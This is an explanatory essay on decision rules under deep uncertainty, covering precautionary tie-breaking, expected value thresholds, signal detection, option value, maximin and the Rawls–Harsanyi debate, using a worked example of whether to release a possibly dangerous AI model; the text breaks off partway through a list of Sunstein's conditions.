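# Asymmetric Tie-Breaking Rules under Deep Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Decisions

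## What is an evidential tie, and what does it mean to break it toward the worse outcome?

Regulators, courts and companies often have to decide whether to allow something before anyone knows if it is safe. Many use an asymmetric tie-breaking rule, which means that when the evidence doesn't settle the question, they decide as if the worse answer were true. Examples include maximin, the rule to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and versions of the precautionary principle, which allow or require protective action before scientists have established the harm. Laws that put the burden of proof on the maker of a drug or chemical work similarly, because the maker loses if the evidence stays inconclusive.

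Leaning toward the worse outcome reduces mistaken permissions, which allow something that turns out to be harmful or useless. It also increases mistaken restrictions, which block or delay something that would have been safe and beneficial. Much of the argument about these rules is over whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

A person can decide as if something were true without believing it. Toxicologists commonly estimate an acceptable dose for people by dividing a level of exposure that proved acceptable in animal experiments by 100. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes such factors as defaults, which regulators use while they lack adequate information and should replace once they have it. A regulator who divides by 100 need not believe that people are 100 times as sensitive as laboratory animals.

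### Options, states and expected value

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of options, states and outcomes. Options are what the decision-maker can do. States are the facts outside the decision-maker's control that affect the result, and an outcome is what follows from one option in one state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker's options are to take an umbrella or leave it, the states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are staying dry but encumbered, getting wet, and staying dry with free hands.

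The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

EV(option) = Σ (probability of the state × payoff of the option in that state)

Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, and the walker rates being wet at 0, being dry but carrying an umbrella at 5, and being dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker does better to take it. If the ratings are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4. Calculating expected value therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how probable each one is.

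### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Often nobody has reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes of a decision. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for uncertainty they cannot. An insurer faces risk, because past records show how often each outcome occurs in a large group of similar cases. Someone in a nearly unique situation has no such records, and so faces what later writers call Knightian uncertainty.

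Many positions lie between these two. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) uses "bounded uncertainty" for cases in which analysts know only that a probability lies within some band. A band from 1.99% to 2% is close to ordinary risk, while a band from 1% to 99% is close to pure Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein also distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance, in which people cannot even list the possible harms.

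Deep uncertainty is a broader term that covers disagreement as well as lack of knowledge. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible results. If two groups of experts were each confident in a different estimate, a regulator with no good way to choose between them would still be deeply uncertain.

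### The release example

A simple example helps compare the rules. A developer has trained an AI model that is either harmless or dangerous. The developer can release it, release it with safeguards that reduce its usefulness and the damage it could do, or hold it back. The evidence puts the probability of danger somewhere between 1% and 20%, and gives no reason to prefer any number in that range. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, with holding the model back set at zero.

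| Option | Payoff if harmless | Payoff if dangerous | Expected value at 1% danger | At 2% | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1000 | 89 | 78 | 45 | −120 |
| Release with safeguards | 80 | −200 | 77.2 | 74.4 | 66 | 24 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability of danger, plain release has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p*, or 100 − 1100*p*. Safeguarded release has an expected value of 80(1 − *p*) − 200*p*, or 80 − 280*p*. The two are equal when 820*p* = 20, or *p* is about 2.4%. Plain release has the higher expected value below that point, and safeguarded release has the higher expected value above it. Since the evidence allows probabilities on both sides, comparing expected values does not give a single answer. This is an evidential tie, a state in which the evidence does not settle which option is better or which hypothesis to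 act on.

Holding is not part of the tie, because safeguarded release is worth at least 24 everywhere in the range and would fall below zero only if the probability of danger were above about 28.6%. A decision-maker who cannot say how probable the danger is can therefore still rule out holding on expected value. Sunstein makes the same point with a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth its cost wherever in that range the benefits lie. Uncertainty creates a tie only when some of the open possibilities favour one option and others favour another.

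A tie between options also differs from a tie between hypotheses. When the probability of danger is between 1% and 20%, the model is at least four times as likely to be harmless as dangerous, yet the choice between plain and safeguarded release remains open. If the hypotheses were tied, with a 50% chance of danger, the choice would be easy. Plain release would have an expected value of −450 and safeguarded release −60, so the developer should hold.

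### Three kinds of tie

The simplest kind of tie occurs when the evidence is evenly balanced. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, gives the example of someone who believes a coin is fair. That person is equally confident in heads and tails, and the slightest sign that the coin favours heads is enough to make them more confident in heads. In the release example, this kind of tie would require evidence that put the probability of danger at almost exactly 2.4%.

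When the evidence is evenly balanced, which is rare, the tie-breaking rule decides the outcome. In the US Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of a disabled boy had challenged the education plan that a Maryland school district offered him. The administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden of proof, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, as the side seeking relief, and remarked that very few cases of this type would be evenly balanced.

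A tie is harder to break when the evidence leaves open a set of probabilities, some of which favor one action and some another. Schoenfield imagines a detective who must decide whether Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 blame Smith, who also owned the gun. But Smith has an alibi, the footprints at the scene belong to Jones, and a fairly accurate lie detector also implicates Jones. The detective has no idea who did it. If it then emerges that 69 witnesses blamed Smith, the evidence against Smith is a little stronger, but the detective still has no idea. The extra witness would have broken a tie like the coin's.

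Schoenfield represents the detective's state of mind with a set of probabilities, some of which make Smith the more likely culprit and others Jones. The new witness raises the probability of Smith's guilt in every member of the set, but not by enough to make them all favor the same suspect. Similarly, in the release example, a reassuring test that lowered the top of the range from 20% to 15% would leave the choice between plain and safeguarded release as open as before. New evidence would break the tie only if it moved the whole range to one side of 2.4%.

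Not everyone accepts that such ties should exist. One way to remove them is to apply the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no information about their probabilities. If the developer spread its confidence evenly over the range from 1% to 20%, the average probability of danger would be 10.5%, and safeguarded release would beat plain release by 50.6 to −15.5. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, because by assumption there is no reason to think the possibilities equally likely. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga argues that a rational person's probabilities should be single numbers, even when the right number is hard to name. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, and it is hard to say how confident one should be that toothpaste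 will come out next.

Schoenfield takes a position between these two. She holds that evidence always supports some precise probability, but that people with limited reasoning ability are not always obliged to have one. If she is right, a perfect reasoner would never be in the detective's position. This doesn't much help a regulator or developer, who has to act on the judgments real people can make.

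The remaining kind of tie comes from a standard of proof, which fixes how strong the evidence must be before the party with the burden of proof wins. The evidence may clearly favour one side and still fall short of the standard. A jury that thinks a defendant is probably guilty, but has a reasonable doubt, must acquit. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court described three standards of proof in American law. An ordinary civil claim needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Some more serious civil matters need "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. If lawmakers or judges raise the standard, evidence that used to be enough to settle some cases becomes inconclusive.

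### Tie-breakers, margins and vetoes

A pure tie-breaker applies only when other considerations leave the options evenly matched. Under US law, for example, the Department of Veterans Affairs must decide a disability claim in the veteran's favour when the evidence for and against it is in "approximate balance". One of the veterans in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder by one physician, but two others had concluded that he did not have the condition and a fourth thought the matter debatable. The board that heard his claim found one of the negative reports especially persuasive and concluded that the evidence was not in balance, so the tie-breaking rule did not apply. The Supreme Court upheld the decision, holding that reviewing courts should overturn a finding about balance only for clear error. A pure tie-breaker is therefore narrow, and its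 use depends heavily on who decides whether there is a tie.

Other rules require the evidence to favor one side by a margin, so they apply even when the evidence leans one way. *Addington* concerned how strong the evidence must be before a state may confine someone indefinitely in a mental hospital. The Court held that a bare preponderance was not enough, because wrongful confinement could injure the individual far more than wrongful release could harm the state. It required more than a preponderance but less than the criminal standard. The justices conceded that no directly relevant studies showed how well jurors understand the differences between such standards, so the size of the margin in practice is hard to know.

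A veto goes further by removing an option from consideration, however well it does otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a rule from the philosopher Martin Peterson that rules out any option with a non-zero probability of leading to an outcome below some fixed level. The rule does not determine which of the remaining options to choose.

To see the differences, suppose instead that everyone in the release example agrees on a 2% probability of danger. Plain release is then worth 78 and safeguarded release 74.4. This is not a tie, so a pure tie-breaker has no effect and the developer releases the model without safeguards. Under a margin rule, the developer may omit the safeguards only if doing so is better by at least 10 points. The lead is just 3.6 points, so this rule requires safeguards, and it would do so until the probability of danger fell to about 1.2%. A veto on any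 outcome worse than −500 also rules out plain release, and would do so even if the probability of danger were one in a million.

With the original range of 1% to 20%, a pure tie-breaker can choose only between plain and safeguarded release, because holding is not one of the tied options. Leaning toward the worse outcome can then mean different things, depending on which worse answer the developer assumes. Assuming a 20% probability of danger, the highest the evidence allows, leads to safeguarded release, while assuming that the model is certainly dangerous leads to holding, which maximin also selects.

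### Favouring the status quo is a different rule

Courts usually resolve ties in favour of the existing state of affairs. In *Schaffer* the Supreme Court quoted a standard legal treatise that assigns the burden of proof to the plaintiff, as the party who "generally seeks to change the present state of affairs". This default does not depend on which mistake would be worse. Officials can also award ties to a group they want to protect. The US Department of Labor once had a "true doubt" rule, under which a coal miner claiming black lung benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), because federal law put the burden of proof on the party seeking benefits.

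For a new product, breaking a tie toward the status quo and breaking it toward the worse outcome often lead to the same decision, since keeping the product off the market both preserves the present situation and prevents the harm it might cause. If the product is already in use, the first rule leaves it on sale while the evidence remains inconclusive, and the second restricts it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, where people disregarded signs of harm because nobody had yet proved a causal link to lung disease. When the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

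The rules would differ in the same way for the developer in the example if the doubts arose after the model had been released to the public without safeguards. If the probability of danger were again somewhere between 1% and 20%, a status-quo rule would leave the model as it is, while a rule that leaned toward the worse outcome would require the developer to add safeguards or withdraw it.

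## How much caution does expected value already recommend?

Maximising expected value already leads to caution when a mistaken permission costs more than a mistaken restriction. Suppose the developer in the release example can only hold the model back, for a payoff of 0, or release it without safeguards, for a gain of 100 or a loss of 1000. If *p* is the probability of danger, release is better only when 100(1 − *p*) is greater than 1000*p*, which means that *p* must be below 100/1100, or about 9.1%. The general formula is:

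Threshold = benefit ÷ (benefit + loss)

A developer who thought the model 90% likely to be harmless would therefore hold it back, without using any tie-breaking rule. The threshold would be 50% if the loss were 100, and about 1% if it were 10,000. The developer weighs evidence of danger and safety the same way throughout, and the asymmetry comes entirely from the payoffs.

In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Brian Tomasik prefers using expected value to presuming the worst until someone proves otherwise. He imagines two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. The first looks very likely to cause cancer, and the second shows no sign of it. A regulator who presumed the worst about both would spend as much effort controlling the second as the first. Tomasik thinks it is more useful to give them rough probabilities of causing cancer, such as 0.9 and 0.4.

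His other example is a new chemical for bleaching paper, which would replace chlorine at no extra cost. Chlorine bleaching produces dioxin, an extremely potent carcinogen in laboratory animals. Nobody has studied the new chemical's by-products, but they are very probably less harmful than dioxin, so paper mills should switch. Assuming the worst would mean treating the by-products as equally harmful, which would leave no reason to switch.

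Tomasik still favours great caution about technologies unlike anything that came before, such as molecular nanotechnology. People can use such a technology for billions of years if it works, so a delay would lose relatively little of the benefit. Even a low probability of danger justifies going slowly, because the damage could last indefinitely. His main reservation is that cautious developers may need to keep up with reckless ones to build defences against them.

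Expected value is still more permissive than a veto. If the probability of danger were one in a million, holding would be the better choice only if the possible loss exceeded about 100 million units.

### How strong must the evidence be?

The threshold applies to a probability, but a regulator usually has a test result that either a harmless or a harmful product could produce. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, works out how to act on such results using signal detection theory, a statistical method for choosing a cut-off when evidence is noisy.

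The method starts with the costs of the four things that can happen. In the release example they are as follows, with a benefit counted as a negative cost:

| | Model is dangerous | Model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 (mistaken restriction) |
| Release | 1000 (mistaken permission) | −100 |

Only the differences within each column matter. Releasing a dangerous model is worse than holding it by 1000, while holding a harmless model is worse than releasing it by 100.

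The next step is to measure the strength of the evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the observed result from a dangerous model divided by the probability of getting it from a harmless one. A ratio of 3 favours danger by three to one, and a ratio of 1/3 favours safety by the same amount. Expected costs are lowest if the regulator restricts the product whenever the likelihood ratio is above a critical value:

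Critical likelihood ratio = (prior probability of harmless ÷ prior probability of dangerous) × (extra cost of mistaken restriction ÷ extra cost of mistaken permission)

Suppose that before the test the model is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. The critical ratio is then 1 × 100/1000, or 0.1, so the developer should release the model only if the evidence favours safety by more than ten to one. Evidence that favoured safety by eight to one would not be enough, because it would leave a one in nine chance of danger, or about 11%, which is above the 9.1% threshold.

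The prior probability matters as much as how bad each mistake would be. If the developer had started with a 5% probability of danger, the critical ratio would be 19 × 0.1, or 1.9. The developer should then release the model unless the evidence favours danger by more than 1.9 to one, even though a mistaken permission is ten times as bad as a mistaken refusal.

Scientists normally use a fixed cut-off instead. In many fields they accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none, whatever the consequences of a mistake. Kaivanto sees the precautionary principle as a way to compensate for the mismatch between this convention and what policymakers need. He argues that nobody would need the principle if scientists reported probabilities and policymakers combined them with the harm each error would cause.

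### Red, amber and green lights

How well the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones also affects how often the developer makes each mistake. Kaivanto measures this with a discriminability index, *d′*, which is the gap between the average results for harmful and harmless products, divided by the standard deviation of the results. A test with a *d′* of 0 is no better than tossing a coin, while at 4 the two sets of results barely overlap.

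When both sets of results follow bell curves with the same spread, the best cut-off lies ln(critical likelihood ratio)/*d′* + *d′*/2 standard deviations above the average for harmless products. Applying this to the case with equal priors and a tenfold difference in costs gives the following results:

| *d′* | Harmless models held back | Dangerous models released | Average cost of errors per model |
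|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 50.0 |
| 1 | 96.4% | 0.3% | 49.5 |
| 2 | 56.0% | 1.6% | 35.9 |
| 3 | 23.2% | 1.2% | 17.4 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 6.4 |

A developer with a weak test does best by holding back nearly every model. The average loss from errors is then about 50 per model, because half the models are harmless and holding back each of those forfeits 100. Better tests reduce the total loss mostly by letting the developer release more harmless models. As tests improve, the share of dangerous models released rises at first, from 0.3% to 1.6%, because the developer no longer has to hold back nearly every model.

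Kaivanto divides these situations into three zones. A regulator should give a red light, restricting the product without waiting for more tests, when a result good enough to justify release is too improbable to be worth waiting for. The regulator chooses the threshold for "too improbable". If it is 1%, the case with a *d′* of 0.5 gets a red light, but the case with a *d′* of 1 doesn't, because 3.6% of harmless models would still pass.

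A green light is appropriate in the opposite situation, when a result bad enough to justify restriction is too unlikely to be worth waiting for. If the prior probability of danger were one in 10,000, a test with a *d′* of 1 would almost never produce strong enough evidence to justify holding the model, so the developer should release it. An amber zone lies between these extremes, where test results could reasonably change the decision and the regulator should wait and monitor.

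The costs of a restriction must include any new hazards it creates. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, industry replaced them with compounds that damaged ozone less or not at all. But some substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and substitutes could be many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Such harms add to the cost of restriction whether or not the original product was dangerous, so they raise the critical ratio and make a red light less likely. Even after a red light, Kaivanto would impose a restriction only if its total benefits exceeded its costs.

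### When the science cannot discriminate

If *d′* is 0, harmful and harmless products are equally likely to produce any given test result, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. The decision then depends only on whether the critical ratio is above or below 1, that is, on which mistake has the greater loss when weighted by the prior probability of the state in which it would occur.

With equal priors, the critical ratio in the release example is 0.1, so the developer should hold the model. With a 5% prior probability of danger, it is 1.9, so the developer should release it. Any difference between the expected losses, however small, decides the matter, so there is no amber zone. Uninformative science therefore doesn't always favour restriction, even when mistakenly permitting something would be the worse error.

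Kaivanto uses this result to explain why people who distrust science become polarised. Anyone who thinks that scientists cannot tell harmful products from harmless ones will treat *d′* as 0, whatever its real value. People who expect mistaken permissions to do slightly more harm than mistaken bans will then want a ban, while people who expect the opposite will want no restrictions. Evidence that might have brought the two groups together does not change what either group wants.

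### The value of waiting

So far the developer has had to make one final decision. If more information is coming and release cannot be undone, expected value gives an additional reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this idea for decisions about whether to develop wild land, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it for two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second, while land preserved in the first can still be developed or preserved once people have learned which use is better.

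The release example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the probability of danger is 5% and release is permanent. Waiting a year would reveal whether the model is dangerous but reduce the benefit of releasing a harmless one from 100 to 90. Releasing now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000, or 45. An analyst who overlooked this information would value release in a year at 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1000, or 35.5, and would recommend releasing immediately.

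But a developer who waits will release the model only if it turns out to be harmless, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5. The difference of 50 between the two valuations of waiting is the option value, which economists also call quasi-option value. Fisher shows that this value is never negative and does not depend on risk aversion. With these numbers, releasing now is better than waiting only if the probability of danger is below about 1%, compared with the original threshold of 9.1%.

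This argument assumes that the developer can learn without releasing the model. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) also assumes that society learns about risks as time passes, and finds that the best policy is gradual adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harms are discovered only through use, with a probability proportional to the scale of adoption, so a regulator who blocks a technology learns nothing about its harms.

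Whether this favours speed or caution depends on whether adoption is reversible. Suppose the payoffs in the release example recur in each of two periods, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the developer can withdraw a harmful model after the first period, release is worthwhile when the probability of danger is below about 16%, because the first period also provides information. (The threshold stated in the 2024 draft has a sign error, but the 16% figure follows from the draft's expression for expected welfare.) If release is permanent, an immediate full release is best only when the probability is below 5%. Between 5% and 9.1%, it is best to start with a partial release and expand it if no harm appears.

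A limited release may therefore be better than either full release or none. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the regulator either permits a product immediately or first requires a trial on a limited group of users and uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning through use with learning as time passes. It proposes an adjustable cap on how quickly a firm can scale up a technology, which the regulator changes as information arrives. Going slowly is valuable in this model because the firm cannot later reverse the scaling.

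Option value fits into Kaivanto's framework as part of the cost of mistakenly permitting a harmful product, since permitting it too early also forfeits the chance to decide with better tests. He points out that a red light can be justified without option value. If no better tests are coming, waiting has none, but restricting the product may still have a lower expected cost than permitting it.

### When learning argues for less precaution

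The prospect of learning can also be a reason to take fewer precautions now. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a product that may turn out to be toxic, where the damage depends on total use over time. They compare two societies that face the same risk today, only one of which expects to learn more about it before the next period, and ask which should consume less of the product now.

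Better information lets people adjust their later consumption to the true danger, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to sacrifice today. But it also makes their future consumption more variable, since the news may be very good or very bad. People who want a reserve against an uncertain future will respond by consuming less now.

For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, the second effect outweighs the first if absolute prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Both are defined from the utility function *v*, which gives the value people place on each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, −*v″*/*v′*, measures how much people dislike risk, and absolute prudence, −*v‴*/*v″*, measures how much a future risk makes them want to save.

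For a common family of utility functions, risk aversion is γ/*x* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*x* at consumption level *x*, so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail. If γ is exactly 1, learning has no effect on current consumption.

In their numerical example with γ at 0.5, better information reduces current consumption from 10 units to 4. Adding a constraint that people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays reduces it further, to less than 2. With γ at 2, better information increases current consumption unless the constraint applies, in which case the two effects oppose each other and consumption sometimes falls and sometimes rises.

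Precautions can be irreversible too. A society that builds expensive pollution controls and then learns that the pollution was harmless cannot get its money back. Gollier and Treich conclude that, once such effects are included, the advice to preserve more flexibility when there is more uncertainty has "a weak economic basis". Arrow and Fisher's result is sound for an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to develop a piece of land, but it does not show that uncertainty always justifies stronger measures now.

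### What the method cannot do

All these calculations require probabilities and losses. The 9.1% threshold falls inside the original range of 1% to 20%, so we cannot tell whether plain release or holding has the higher expected value.

A test could settle the choice only if its result were strong enough. If the developer starts from a 20% probability of danger, it needs evidence that favours safety by more than 2.5 to one before releasing the model. If it starts from 1%, it should release the model unless the evidence favours danger by more than 9.9 to one. For any result between these two, the decision still depends on the starting probability.

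Uncertainty about costs creates the same difficulty. If the loss from a dangerous model could be anywhere from 200 to 10,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 33% to 1%. Kaivanto acknowledges that interest groups will dispute the costs, the assumptions about test results and the regulator's tolerance. He also thinks general-purpose AI has too many possible uses for anyone to list the costs. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for the possibility that developers are more optimistic about harms than the rest of society.

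The value of waiting can be just as uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe without delaying development by more than a year. How much protection the delay provides depends on how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

In Gan's scenario, development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator can allow at most 30 months. If the productivity of safety research is fitted to one group of forecasters' judgments, a company would need to spend at least 17.2 months on safety research, using all its computing power, to bring the final model's risk under the cap. If safety research were half as productive, the company would need more than 34 months, and no policy could meet both the 30-month limit and the risk cap.

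Tomasik accepts that choosing probabilities is inexact and somewhat arbitrary, but argues that assuming one particular result is even more arbitrary. This is a good objection to treating every untested chemical as if it were as toxic as dioxin. But it does not help the developer choose a number between 1% and 20%, and here the decision depends on that number.

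## When is it reasonable to choose by the worst case alone?

A decision-maker who has no usable probability can still apply maximin, which selects the option with the highest score on this measure:

Maximin score(option) = lowest payoff of the option across all states

In the release example, the scores are −1000 for plain release, −200 for release with safeguards and 0 for holding, so the developer should hold the model back. The 1% to 20% range for the probability of danger does not affect this choice, and the developer would also hold if the probability were one in a million.

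The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who set out a general theory of statistical decisions in 1950. Wald wanted to know how to choose a procedure for acting on data when the state of the world that produced the data is unknown. For each possible state, he averaged a procedure's losses over the data that might arise, then judged the procedure by its worst average. According to the economist John Harsanyi, whose *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) is the best-known attack on maximin, most theorists favoured it or a close relative from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, then began to notice how often such rules led to unacceptable choices.

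### Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best one available in the same state. The regret is the difference between their payoffs, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Leonid Hurwicz, also writing in 1951, proposed taking a weighted average of each option's best and worst payoffs. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) gives the formula, in which the decision-maker chooses a weight α between 0 and 1:

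Hurwicz score(option) = α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff

Maximin is the special case in which α is 0. The three rules give these results in the release example:

| Option | Worst payoff | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret | Hurwicz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −1000 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1100α − 1000 |
| Release with safeguards | −200 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 280α − 200 |
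| Hold | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Minimax regret also selects holding, but it is more sensitive than maximin to the size of the losses. If the safeguards limited the damage to 90, the largest regret from safeguarded release would be 90, and minimax regret would select it. Maximin would still select holding, even if the damage were only 1.

Under the Hurwicz rule, the developer holds the model back if α is below about 71%, releases it with safeguards if α is between 71% and 97.6%, and releases it without safeguards if α is higher. These cutoffs are 100% minus the expected-value thresholds of 28.6% and 2.4%. Both releases do best when the model is harmless, so α has the same effect as a probability that it is harmless. But the developer chooses α, and evidence about the model doesn't determine it.

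### Which axioms separate the rules

*Games Against Nature* (John Milnor, 1951; final version 1954) compares such rules by the axioms they satisfy. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) restates the results. All three rules satisfy the axioms that the labels on the states do not matter, that an option with a higher payoff in every state is better, and that describing a state in more detail, without changing any payoffs, should not change the decision. The last axiom rules out giving every state an equal probability, because if "dangerous" were one of two states, splitting it into two kinds of danger would raise its total probability from a half to two thirds.

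Maximin and the Hurwicz rule also satisfy an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option cannot change how the existing options rank against each other. Minimax regret violates this axiom. Suppose the developer could also release a more powerful version of the model, worth 300 if harmless and −5000 if dangerous. Nobody using minimax regret would choose this version, but adding it raises the largest regret to 300 for holding and to only 220 for safeguarded release, so the developer should now release the original model with safeguards.

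Hurwicz, working with Kenneth Arrow, showed that axioms of this kind leave only the best and worst payoffs relevant. Their paper, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972), uses them to characterise complete ignorance. A simplified proof in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) runs as follows, with numbers added here:

1. Option A pays −1000, −1000 and 100 in three states, while option B pays 100, 100 and −1000.
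2. Neither option distinguishes the first two states, so they can be merged. A then pays −1000 and 100, and B pays 100 and −1000.
3. The labels do not matter, so A and B are equally good, even though A is disastrous in two of the original states and B in only one.
4. An option that pays −1000, something in between, and 100 can be no worse than A and no better than B, so it must be equally good as well.

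This conclusion is strange because, if the payoffs of B are reordered as −1000, 100 and 100, B is never worse than A and is better in one state. If we also require that such an option be strictly preferred, the axioms contradict each other. The proof's author likes Hurwicz's general approach but concludes that looking only at the extremes is too restrictive.

Maximin, unlike the Hurwicz rule, satisfies convexity, which requires that tossing a coin between two equally good options be at least as good as choosing either. Suppose one option pays 100 in the first of three states and nothing otherwise, while another pays 100 only in the second. Each has a Hurwicz score of 100α. Tossing a coin between them gives an expected payoff of 50 in each of the first two states and 0 in the third, so its score is 50α. The Hurwicz rule therefore ranks the coin toss below either option unless α is 0, in which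 case the rule is maximin and depends only on the worst payoff.

Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If every payoff in the good state is higher than every payoff in the bad one, a rule that ignores the bad state also satisfies the axioms. In the release table, the two sets of payoffs meet only at zero, which is not enough overlap for the theorem to apply. The case for maximin in this example therefore has to rest on something other than these axioms.

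### Rawls's conditions and Harsanyi's flight

The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin its best-known defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would occupy in it, and argued that they would protect whoever ended up worst off. Rawls did not recommend maximin for decisions in general. He thought it plausible when three conditions hold together:

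- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that one could hardly accept.

Harsanyi replied with the example of someone choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York, where they live, and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there the next day, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, so maximin requires staying, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. The same reasoning would forbid crossing a street or driving over a bridge. Harsanyi argued that maximin goes wrong because it lets an event control a decision no matter how improbable the event is.

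This case meets only the third of Rawls's conditions for using maximin. It fails the first because airlines' accident records give a reliable probability of a crash, and the second because the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. The example therefore refutes maximin as a general rule, but Rawls had not proposed it as one.

Harsanyi also conceded that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but held that it does so only when expected value would give the same advice or nearly the same. Suppose that releasing the model would gain only 1 if it were harmless and still lose 1000 if it were dangerous. Expected value then favours holding whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1%. The whole range from 1% to 20% is above that threshold, so the two rules agree, as Harsanyi predicted.

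If the evidence allowed any probability from one in a million to 20%, expected value would no longer give a single answer. Under maximin, the developer would still hold, giving up at most 1. This is a narrow case in which Rawls's conditions support a decision that expected value leaves open. If release had no benefit, holding would be at least as good in both states, so the developer would not need maximin to choose it. As the possible benefit grows, Rawls's second condition fails.

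Choosing by the worst case alone fails in the original release example, where safeguarded release could gain 80 and has a positive expected value at every probability in the range. Γ-maximin, which takes the worst case over the open probabilities rather than the outcomes, would select safeguarded release.

Harsanyi would not have accepted that the developer lacks a probability. A sensible person offered a free choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses will take one of the bets, and taking the first shows that they treat the candidate's chance of winning as at least 50%. He argued that someone who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. This is too strong for a single decision, because holding the model back is consistent with any probability of danger above 28.6%. The criticism is fairer to make of maximin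 as a general rule, since it would hold the model back even if the loss from safeguarded release were tiny.

Sunstein accepts that choices can reveal subjective probabilities, but denies that this makes the probabilities worth acting on. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. Another common objection is that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection presupposes known probabilities, so it fails when there are none. He grants that it has force when people know that the probability lies in a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

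Rawls later gave the first condition a minor role and relied mainly on the other two. His argument then depended less on a complete absence of probabilities, but more on the claim that people would care little for gains above the minimum. Harsanyi had described a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer, who would gain a few months at most. Favouring the worse-off patient seemed wrong to Harsanyi. Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of society and not for how a doctor treats patients. But Harsanyi pointed out that a country allocating medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice.

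### When maximin is attractive for regulation

Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. It lists four conditions under which eliminating the worst case may nonetheless make sense:

1. The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
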